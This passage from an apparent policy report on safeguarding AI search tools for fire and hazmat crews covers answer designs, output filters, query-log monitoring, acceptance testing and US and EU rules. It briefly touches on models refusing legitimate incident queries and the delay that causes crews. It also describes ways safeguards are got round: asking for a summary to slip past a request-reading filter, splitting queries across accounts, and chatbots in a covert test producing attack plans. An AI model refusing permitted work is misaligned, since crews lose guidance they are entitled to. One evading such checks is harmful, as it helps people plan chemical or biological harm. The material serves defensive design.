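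The service should have protections beyond the provider's filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access. A customer could not have detected such a fault from the filter's published refusal rate.

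### A chlorine leak in four designs

Suppose a crew from the example service is at a swimming pool at ten in the evening. A firefighter types "small chlorine leak, how far downwind do we move people?" The service's chlorine procedure gives the distances that the ERG lists for a small spill of an unspecified toxic gas: 150 metres in all directions, then 1.0 kilometre downwind by day or 3.9 kilometres by night. The warning not to aim water at the leak is on the next page.

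**The tool can return only the retrieved passages.** For example, it shows a table of distances exactly as printed, and a firefighter reads the night-time distance from it. Because no model writes any text, none can refuse the request or change a number. The main risk is that a warning about water is in a different passage from the table and doesn't appear. The tool can reduce this risk by showing the whole section, or by attaching any warning that experts have marked as critical.

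A tool can answer by quoting its source documents. For example, a model selects the line containing the protective distance for night-time and the warning about water, and the tool displays both with the document's title, version date and a link. Ordinary software rejects any quotation that doesn't match the original character for character. This check prevents the tool from displaying an invented distance, but the model can still select the daytime figure or omit the warning.

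The model can summarise one document, for example as "Keep everyone 150 metres back and move people up to 3.9 kilometres downwind. Do not aim water at the leak." This is quicker to read than the table, but it omits the words "by night" and "small spill", so a crew that reuses it the next morning, or after the leak grows, will have the wrong distance. Software can confirm that 3.9 kilometres appears in the procedure, but it can't easily check whether the summary kept every condition.

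**Answer freely.** The model combines the procedure with the pool's site plan and a data sheet. It might point out that a care home lies within the downwind distance. With the other designs, the firefighter would learn this only by opening the plan. The model might also use a distance for a different substance, or one recalled from training, which models often get wrong. The firefighter would have to check three documents to find the error.

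| Design | Can merge documents | Can add material from training | Can refuse | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | No | No | No | Access rights and version |
| Quotes with sources | No, but can place quotes side by side | No, if software checks every quote | Yes | Every quoted word |
| Summary of one document | No | Yes | Yes | Figures and units |
| Free answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Figures and cited documents |

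The free answer helps someone planning harm the most, for the same reason that the care home appeared in it. Passages and quotations show verified users only text they could already open, although they make it faster to find. The risk from a summary falls between the two. An accurate summary reveals little beyond the document, but An and colleagues' results show that the model may add material that is not in it.

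Shortening the documents before the model reads them is a weaker control than limiting what it can write. When Nawal and colleagues replaced full pages with summaries, the average score was still 0.58 points higher than without retrieval. When they supplied only the most relevant passages, it was 0.88 points higher. Neither test restricted what the model could write. They did not test a tool that allows only exact quotations, but such a tool would at least remove any sentence that is not in a document.

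The example service could show quotations with the document list for all incident searches. For planning and training, it could allow free-form answers from open documents, since staff have time to check them and an attacker gains little that a public chatbot would not provide. Restricted documents need more care because they may contain the answer an attacker lacks, which is the condition that produced the largest effect in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. If the break-even rule favours written answers about a dangerous site, the service can limit them to the hazmat officers and planners who work with that site's plan.

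### Output filters

An output filter checks the finished answer before the user sees it. For response tools, the most useful checks are simple. Software can confirm that every figure and unit in the answer appears in a cited document, that the user is allowed to open that document, and that the answer includes the document's critical warnings. If a warning is missing, the tool can add it in its original wording.

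A general safety classifier is less precise. When Nawal and colleagues used one to filter their agents' answers, 5.1% still counted as harmful, compared with 47.1% in their main experiment without the filter. The classifier also had a false-positive rate of 21 to 25%. They tested it on answers to harmful requests, so it might make fewer mistakes on a fire service's questions, although response documents contain many of the words that trigger such classifiers.

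Classifiers also differ in how many responses they flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, one classifier flagged 15.8% of the responses to questions about chemical weapons, and another flagged 33.0% of the same responses. A service that buys a classifier should first test it on several hundred of its own approved answers.

Nawal and colleagues also tried a filter that read the request and the retrieved page together. It caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and blocked none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it caught only 35.0%. The filter relied mainly on the request, so a person could often get past it by asking for a summary. It would be particularly weak in a tool that only summarises documents.

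A better check for written answers is whether the cited document supports each sentence. This targets what the model adds from training, and it does not block an approved hazard description merely for sounding dangerous. It would not catch an answer that arranges supported facts into a harmful plan, so the number of documents per answer also needs a limit.

### When the model refuses

The tool shows the document list first for speed, and the list should stay on the screen whatever the model does. If the model refuses, the provider's filter blocks the request, or the connection fails, the firefighter at the swimming pool still has the chlorine procedure at the top of the list. The list contains only documents the firefighter is allowed to open, so showing it reveals nothing the access rules protect.

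A refusal delays users much less if they can open the document from the list. Suppose the model refuses 140 queries a year, and finding the document another way takes three minutes each time. The delays add up to seven hours. If opening it from the list takes 20 seconds, the total falls to about 47 minutes.

The message beside the list should depend on what went wrong. If the documents did not contain an answer, the tool should tell the crew and offer a wider search or the general procedure for unknown materials. If the model declined to answer for safety reasons, the message should be "No written answer available. Open the documents below." It should not suggest that the question was improper, because the crew may then waste time rewording it.

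Anthropic's help page recommends that developers automatically retry a blocked request with an older model. A response tool could do the same in the background, provided the service has tested the older model to the same standard. The retry should use the same documents, access rights and output checks as the original request, so that it does not bypass a justified refusal.

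## Monitoring, testing and responsibility

Access rules cannot stop a verified user who intends harm, or a thief who has a verified user's password. A log of searches may help the service notice either one. The log also shows where the tool fails crews, so it is worth keeping even if nobody misuses the tool.

### What the query log should record

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Account, role and device | Links one person's searches, and shows a login from two places at once |
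| Time, and incident number if there is one | Lets a reviewer match a search to a real incident |
| Words of the query | Show what the user wanted, and which terms the synonym list lacks |
| Documents shown and opened, with versions | Show what a user could have learned, or what a crew relied on |
| Refusals, denied access and emergency overrides | Reveal both probing and over-refusal |
| Written answers, with the model's version | Let staff investigate an error, since the model may answer differently next time |

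The log needs to record only an identifier for each retrieved passage, because storing the text would make the log a second copy of the specialist documents. The tool's written answers exist nowhere else, so the log has to store them with their sensitivity labels. Queries can contain a casualty's medical details, which need the same protection as a patient record.

The log should go to a separate system that administrators cannot edit, because they could otherwise delete records of their own actions. A disconnected device has to save its entries and upload them when it reconnects.

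### Who reads the log, and for how long

A new firefighter who expects a supervisor to read every search may avoid asking a basic question and then make a mistake at an incident. Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* warns that crews might assume management will use AI data to punish them. It advises chiefs to state the purpose of the data, let crews see the data the AI uses, and avoid hidden dashboards.

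The example service could follow most of this advice. Staff who maintain the search would see queries without names. A security reviewer could see the name behind an alarm if a second person agreed. Line managers would have no access, and every user could read their own entries. The service would publish these rules but not the exact thresholds that trigger an alarm, since an insider who knew them could stay just below them. Removing names gives only partial privacy, because a query about a specific factory at 22:04 points to the crew that was there.

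In the EU, using the log to judge staff could also bring legal duties. The EU's AI Act places stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems, including AI that employers use to monitor or evaluate workers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exclude systems that employers use only for safety or to protect property, but it gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour. AI that searches the log for misuse is therefore a borderline case, and would probably count as high-risk if a chief also used its scores in appraisals.

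Six months is a reasonable period to keep names. It gives reviewers time to notice a slow pattern, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the same minimum for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. At 40,000 queries a month, the example service would hold 240,000 named entries at a time. After six months it could delete the names and written answers and keep the queries for improving the search. It would keep entries that belong to an open investigation until the investigation closes. An outside model provider may keep its own copy for a different period, so the service should check the contract.

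### Four real alarms and 400 false ones

Suppose that five of the 40,000 monthly queries are malicious. A detector catches 80% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 4 true alarms (5 × 0.8) and about 400 false ones (39,995 × 0.01):

share of alarms that are real = 4 ÷ (4 + 400) = about 1%

Although the detector correctly classifies 99% of ordinary queries, 99% of its alarms are false. This base-rate problem arises when malicious queries are very rare, because even a small error rate on ordinary queries then produces far more false alarms than true ones.

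Catching all five malicious queries instead of four would barely help, as the share would rise only to 1.2%. Reducing the false flags makes much more difference:

| Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 4 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

In practice, a stricter detector usually also misses more malicious queries. The 1% figure may be optimistic for a tool whose ordinary queries are about toxic gases and explosives, and five malicious queries a month is probably an overestimate for a service that has verified its users. With five a year, there would be about 1,200 alarms for each real one.

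The tool should therefore not block a search because of an alarm. Blocking would stop about 400 legitimate searches a month, some of them by crews at an incident.

People can review the alarms afterwards, but at five minutes each, 404 alarms a month take 34 hours. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they correctly judge 95% of the innocent searches and 95% of the malicious ones, they will still suspect 20 innocent searches and about four malicious ones. Because five in six of these searches are innocent, the next step should be a discreet check or a phone call, not a suspension.

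Checking searches against incident records and training timetables can shorten the review. A search about chlorine needs little explanation if the control room had just sent that crew to a chlorine leak. If these records account for 300 of the false alarms, the review takes under nine hours. An insider could use a real incident as cover, so reviewers should still read a random sample of the searches that the records seem to explain.

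### Patterns instead of single queries

Looking at each account over time is more effective. Suppose each of the 4,000 users makes ten searches a month, and one user makes all five malicious searches. The service raises an alert only when the detector flags three or more searches from the same account in a month.

The detector has a 94% chance of flagging at least three of the five malicious queries (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵). If it wrongly flags 1% of honest searches, an honest user who makes ten searches has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of getting at least three flags. Across all the honest users, that is one false alert every two months, so reviewers have almost nothing to do in a typical month.

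Real results would be worse, because the calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. A hazmat instructor, for example, routinely searches for alarming subjects. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of the instructor's searches, ten searches a month would produce an alert in 32% of months. The service should therefore compare users with others in the same role. The rule also fails if an attacker spreads the five queries across five accounts, so reviewers need to look for accounts that share a device or an unusual interest in one site.

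Software can catch some warning signs by counting events, without a detector. These include repeated attempts to open documents above the user's tier, and opening many site plans without an incident or a planning task. Alerts about these signs should reach the duty officer the same day. A monthly review could come too late, because each chatbot in GAO's covert test produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

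### Acceptance tests

Testing after launch exposes the public to any faults. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live emergency medical calls in 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). The department had not addressed a 2019 memo that warned AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. Experts now want it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

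The example service could require five tests before launch, with illustrative thresholds:

| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for each role | 300 realistic queries per role, with every safeguard on | Every critical document that the role may open is in the first five results |
| Access beyond the user's tier | Attempts to reach every restricted document from each role that lacks access | Nothing gets through except notices that the service approved |
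| Question pairs | 300 pairs of similar questions, one harmless and one harmful | The tool refuses at most three harmless questions, and experts judge no answer to a harmful one dangerous |
| Loss of network | The first two tests again, on a device disconnected for 48 hours | The same results for all documents stored on the device, and a complete log after it reconnects |
| Repetition | All relevant tests after each change to the model or documents | Every test still meets its criterion |

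Testing recall by role matters because an overall average can hide a failure in one role. If hospital staff make 5% of the searches and the tool fails on a fifth of those searches, overall recall falls by only one percentage point. If the tool accepts speech, the testers should include people with different accents, for the reason given in the Seattle memo. A service that finds a miss should correct the cause and test with new queries, because the correction may work only on the old ones.

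Software can run the access test on every case. Members of the public lack access to 300 of the service's documents and ordinary responders to 50, which makes 350 combinations of role and document. Testing each combination four ways, by title, by a distinctive sentence, by a request for a summary and by a repeated question, takes 1,400 attempts. Testers should also check whether result counts, suggestions or expired accounts leak restricted information, and the service fails the access test if they find a single leak of any kind.

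The question pairs apply mainly to tools that write answers. In each pair, one question asks how to protect people from a hazard and the other asks for help causing harm with the same hazard. Specialists should write the harmful questions and keep them in the specialist tier. They should also ask follow-up questions, because an attacker in an earlier experiment recovered far more hidden facts after three questions than after one. A provider's terms may forbid such tests, so the service has to get permission first or ask the provider to run them. As with recall, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 safe answers.

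The network test should last two days because some faults appear only when a login or a stored document expires. Testers should also simulate partial failures, such as a working network with no connection to the identity check or the language model.

Repeating every test after each document change could delay an urgent warning. The service could publish a new document in the ranked list once it passes the recall and access tests, and let the model use it once it passes the remaining tests. A provider may change its model or filters without notice. A daily check of 50 questions would have a 92% chance of detecting a change that affects 5% of queries, but only a 39% chance if the change affects 1%.

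If only the question pairs fail, the service can still launch the document list without written answers.

UFF's *Safe and Ethical Use of AI* (2024), a fire-service position paper, calls for testing and monitoring so that AI systems resist misuse. It sets out general principles, so a service still has to choose its own tests and thresholds.

### Publishing code and documents

The developer is the first to decide who can use a tool, and cannot reverse that decision after publishing the code. Smyth and colleagues released ROCSAFE's tools openly and did not discuss misuse controls in their two demonstration papers. The release probably helped attackers little, because ROCSAFE ranked documents with a search engine and a formula that were already public. The release also let other services inspect and adapt the software.

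A developer should decide separately whether to publish the code and whether to publish the documents. A downloaded copy has no login page, query log or reviewer, so publishing a document collection with the code removes every control described so far. Publishing the embeddings also bypasses these controls, because embeddings can reveal part of the text. A developer can publish the code with invented documents, and release real ones only if they are in the open tier. The developer should also tell adopters in the instructions that the ranker does not check who is searching.

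### Research funders

Funders can ask about misuse before anyone builds the tool. The EU's Horizon Europe programme, which funds PEERS, has applicants assess the security issues their project raises. The Commission can then order a closer review, which can restrict who sees the project's results.

CORDIS lists a public "Ethical and Legal Protocol and Compliance Assessment" among the PEERS results. Its description covers the legal and ethical framework the project must follow and whether it does so, but does not mention misuse. A useful misuse review would also cover which code and documents the team will publish, and who will manage accounts after the grant ends. The funder should settle that last point before making the final payment, because it loses most of its influence afterwards.

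### The buying agency and the model provider

The agency that buys a response tool chooses its documents, verifies its users and decides whether it goes live, so it can do more than anyone else to prevent misuse. One senior officer should be responsible for these decisions and have the authority to switch off written answers immediately.

The agency also needs rules for other AI tools, because a firefighter who pastes a restricted site plan into a public chatbot bypasses every access filter. *How Castle Rock Fire built an AI policy* (Bersagel-Briese) describes how a Colorado fire department helped develop a flexible town-wide policy to protect sensitive information and guide responsible use. Such a policy can bind staff without a new law.

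A model provider usually does not know who is using the tool, and the fire service, which does know, cannot inspect the provider's filters. The contract between them should make up for this. It can require the provider to give notice before changing the model, allow the fire service to test the tool with harmful requests, limit how long the provider keeps queries, and name a contact on each side for suspected misuse. A small fire service may have little power to negotiate, so several could buy together.

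### The NIST framework in fire departments

FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026), published in June, proposes that fire departments use the AI Risk Management Framework to evaluate, deploy and govern new AI tools. The framework comes from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, which a service could apply to a response tool as follows:

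- **Govern:** name the officer responsible and set the rules for labels, accounts and logs.
- **Map:** identify who will use the tool, who might misuse it and what harm either an answer or a refusal could do.
- **Measure:** run the acceptance tests and watch the query log.
- **Manage:** decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and plan what to do after a leak.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST states that its actions are not a checklist. NIST is revising the 2023 version. *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a set of NIST slides by Dunietz, notes that risk is hard to measure and that organisations differ in how much they tolerate. A department could therefore follow the framework and still accept a weak safeguard.

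The four functions do not specifically concern attackers, but NIST's separate 2024 profile for generative AI lists easier access to CBRN information as a risk. A fire department should therefore use the profile alongside the four functions. Guidance written for firefighters mostly concerns other products. For example, another NIST publication, by Sampl, Smith and colleagues, gives guidelines for AI in firefighters' electronic safety equipment.

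### The 2024 Homeland Security report

The US government's most direct advice on AI and CBRN misuse came in a report from the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the report. The office finished the 24-page document in April 2024 and released it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

Its recommendations were aimed mainly at AI developers and researchers, but several would suit response tools. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest account of them:

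| Recommendation | How a response tool could apply it |
|---|---|
| Extra credentials for high-risk scientific databases | Verify users before they can open restricted documents |
| Criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that AI could train on | Keep restricted documents off public websites |
| Standard test questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" | Use them for the harmful half of the question pairs |
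| Threat training for testers who pass a background check or hold a security clearance | Use such testers for the harmful questions |
| "Granular release practices" for source code and model weights | Decide separately on code, models and documents |

The standard test questions would have been especially useful because a fire service is poorly placed to judge what makes a chemical or biological answer dangerous. FedScoop noted that it was unclear what this recommendation would involve.

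None of the recommendations was binding. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* reports that the office planned to explore how to put them into practice through existing government groups. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the office has since closed. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, explains that Congress directed the closure in the department's 2026 spending bill, which spread the office's staff, money and functions across the department. A coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led the office.

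Coyle expects the work to lose influence in the department, though he thinks some of the moves make sense. For example, the training programme went to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which already runs much of the department's training. The move might bring the programme closer to fire crews. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise.

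Some AI companies now take steps that resemble the report's recommendations, such as verifying biology researchers, but it is unclear whether the report prompted them to do so. No federal agency appears to have turned the recommendations into rules for response tools.

### EU law on emergency-service AI

The amended text of the AI Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

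One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients, which means deciding who needs treatment first. Software that ranks documents for a crew already at the scene does none of these things, so it is probably not high-risk.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission discusses a system, similar to ROCSAFE, that an on-site commander uses to combine information from responders, drones and sensors for radioactivity or toxins, and to see where casualties are. The Commission links this system to triage but exempts it because it organises existing facts without evaluating them to prioritise patients. ROCSAFE also estimates which threat is most likely, but it does not decide which patient to treat first.

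Adding functions could change a tool's classification:

| Function | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks procedures for a crew at the scene | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Runs training scenarios | Not high-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity | High-risk |
| Recommends how to allocate crews to a developing incident | High-risk |

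The first row is an inference, and the others follow the Commission's examples. The training and live modules of STBERNARD, the EU project that generates deployment procedures, could be classified differently. The training module resembles the third row, while the live module might resemble the last if it recommends where to send people.

A tool built into protective equipment could also be classed as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows this rule by excluding functions that only assist the user.

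The same amendment postponed the duties, moving the date for the emergency-service category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

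The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published on 19 May, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Binding rules and misuse

The duties on high-risk systems are mainly meant to make them accurate, safe and fair, though developers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Neither requirement would apply to a ranking tool that is not classed as high-risk. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models address CBRN misuse, but they apply to the model's provider, not to the fire service that connects the model to its documents.

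| Measure | Binding? | Does it address misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | In general terms, with CBRN in the profile for generative AI |
| 2024 Homeland Security report | No | Yes, mainly for AI developers and laboratories |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Partly, but a plain ranking tool is probably exempt |
| EU duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, for the provider | Yes, including CBRN |
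| US law on worst-case chemical accident analyses | Yes, for officials and approved researchers | Yes, but only for those documents |
| Contract and agency policy | Yes, for the parties and staff | Only if the agency includes it |

The EU has recently shown how a more specific law on misuse could work. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament and Council list filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

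Legislators could write a similar rule for tools that give CBRNE guidance, but its limits would be harder to set because it would also have to protect crews' access. In the United States, Senator Hassan's planned hearing on AI risks may be the next opportunity to discuss such a rule. Until a legislature acts, only two measures in the table, the contract and the agency's own policy, can require every safeguard a particular response tool needs.
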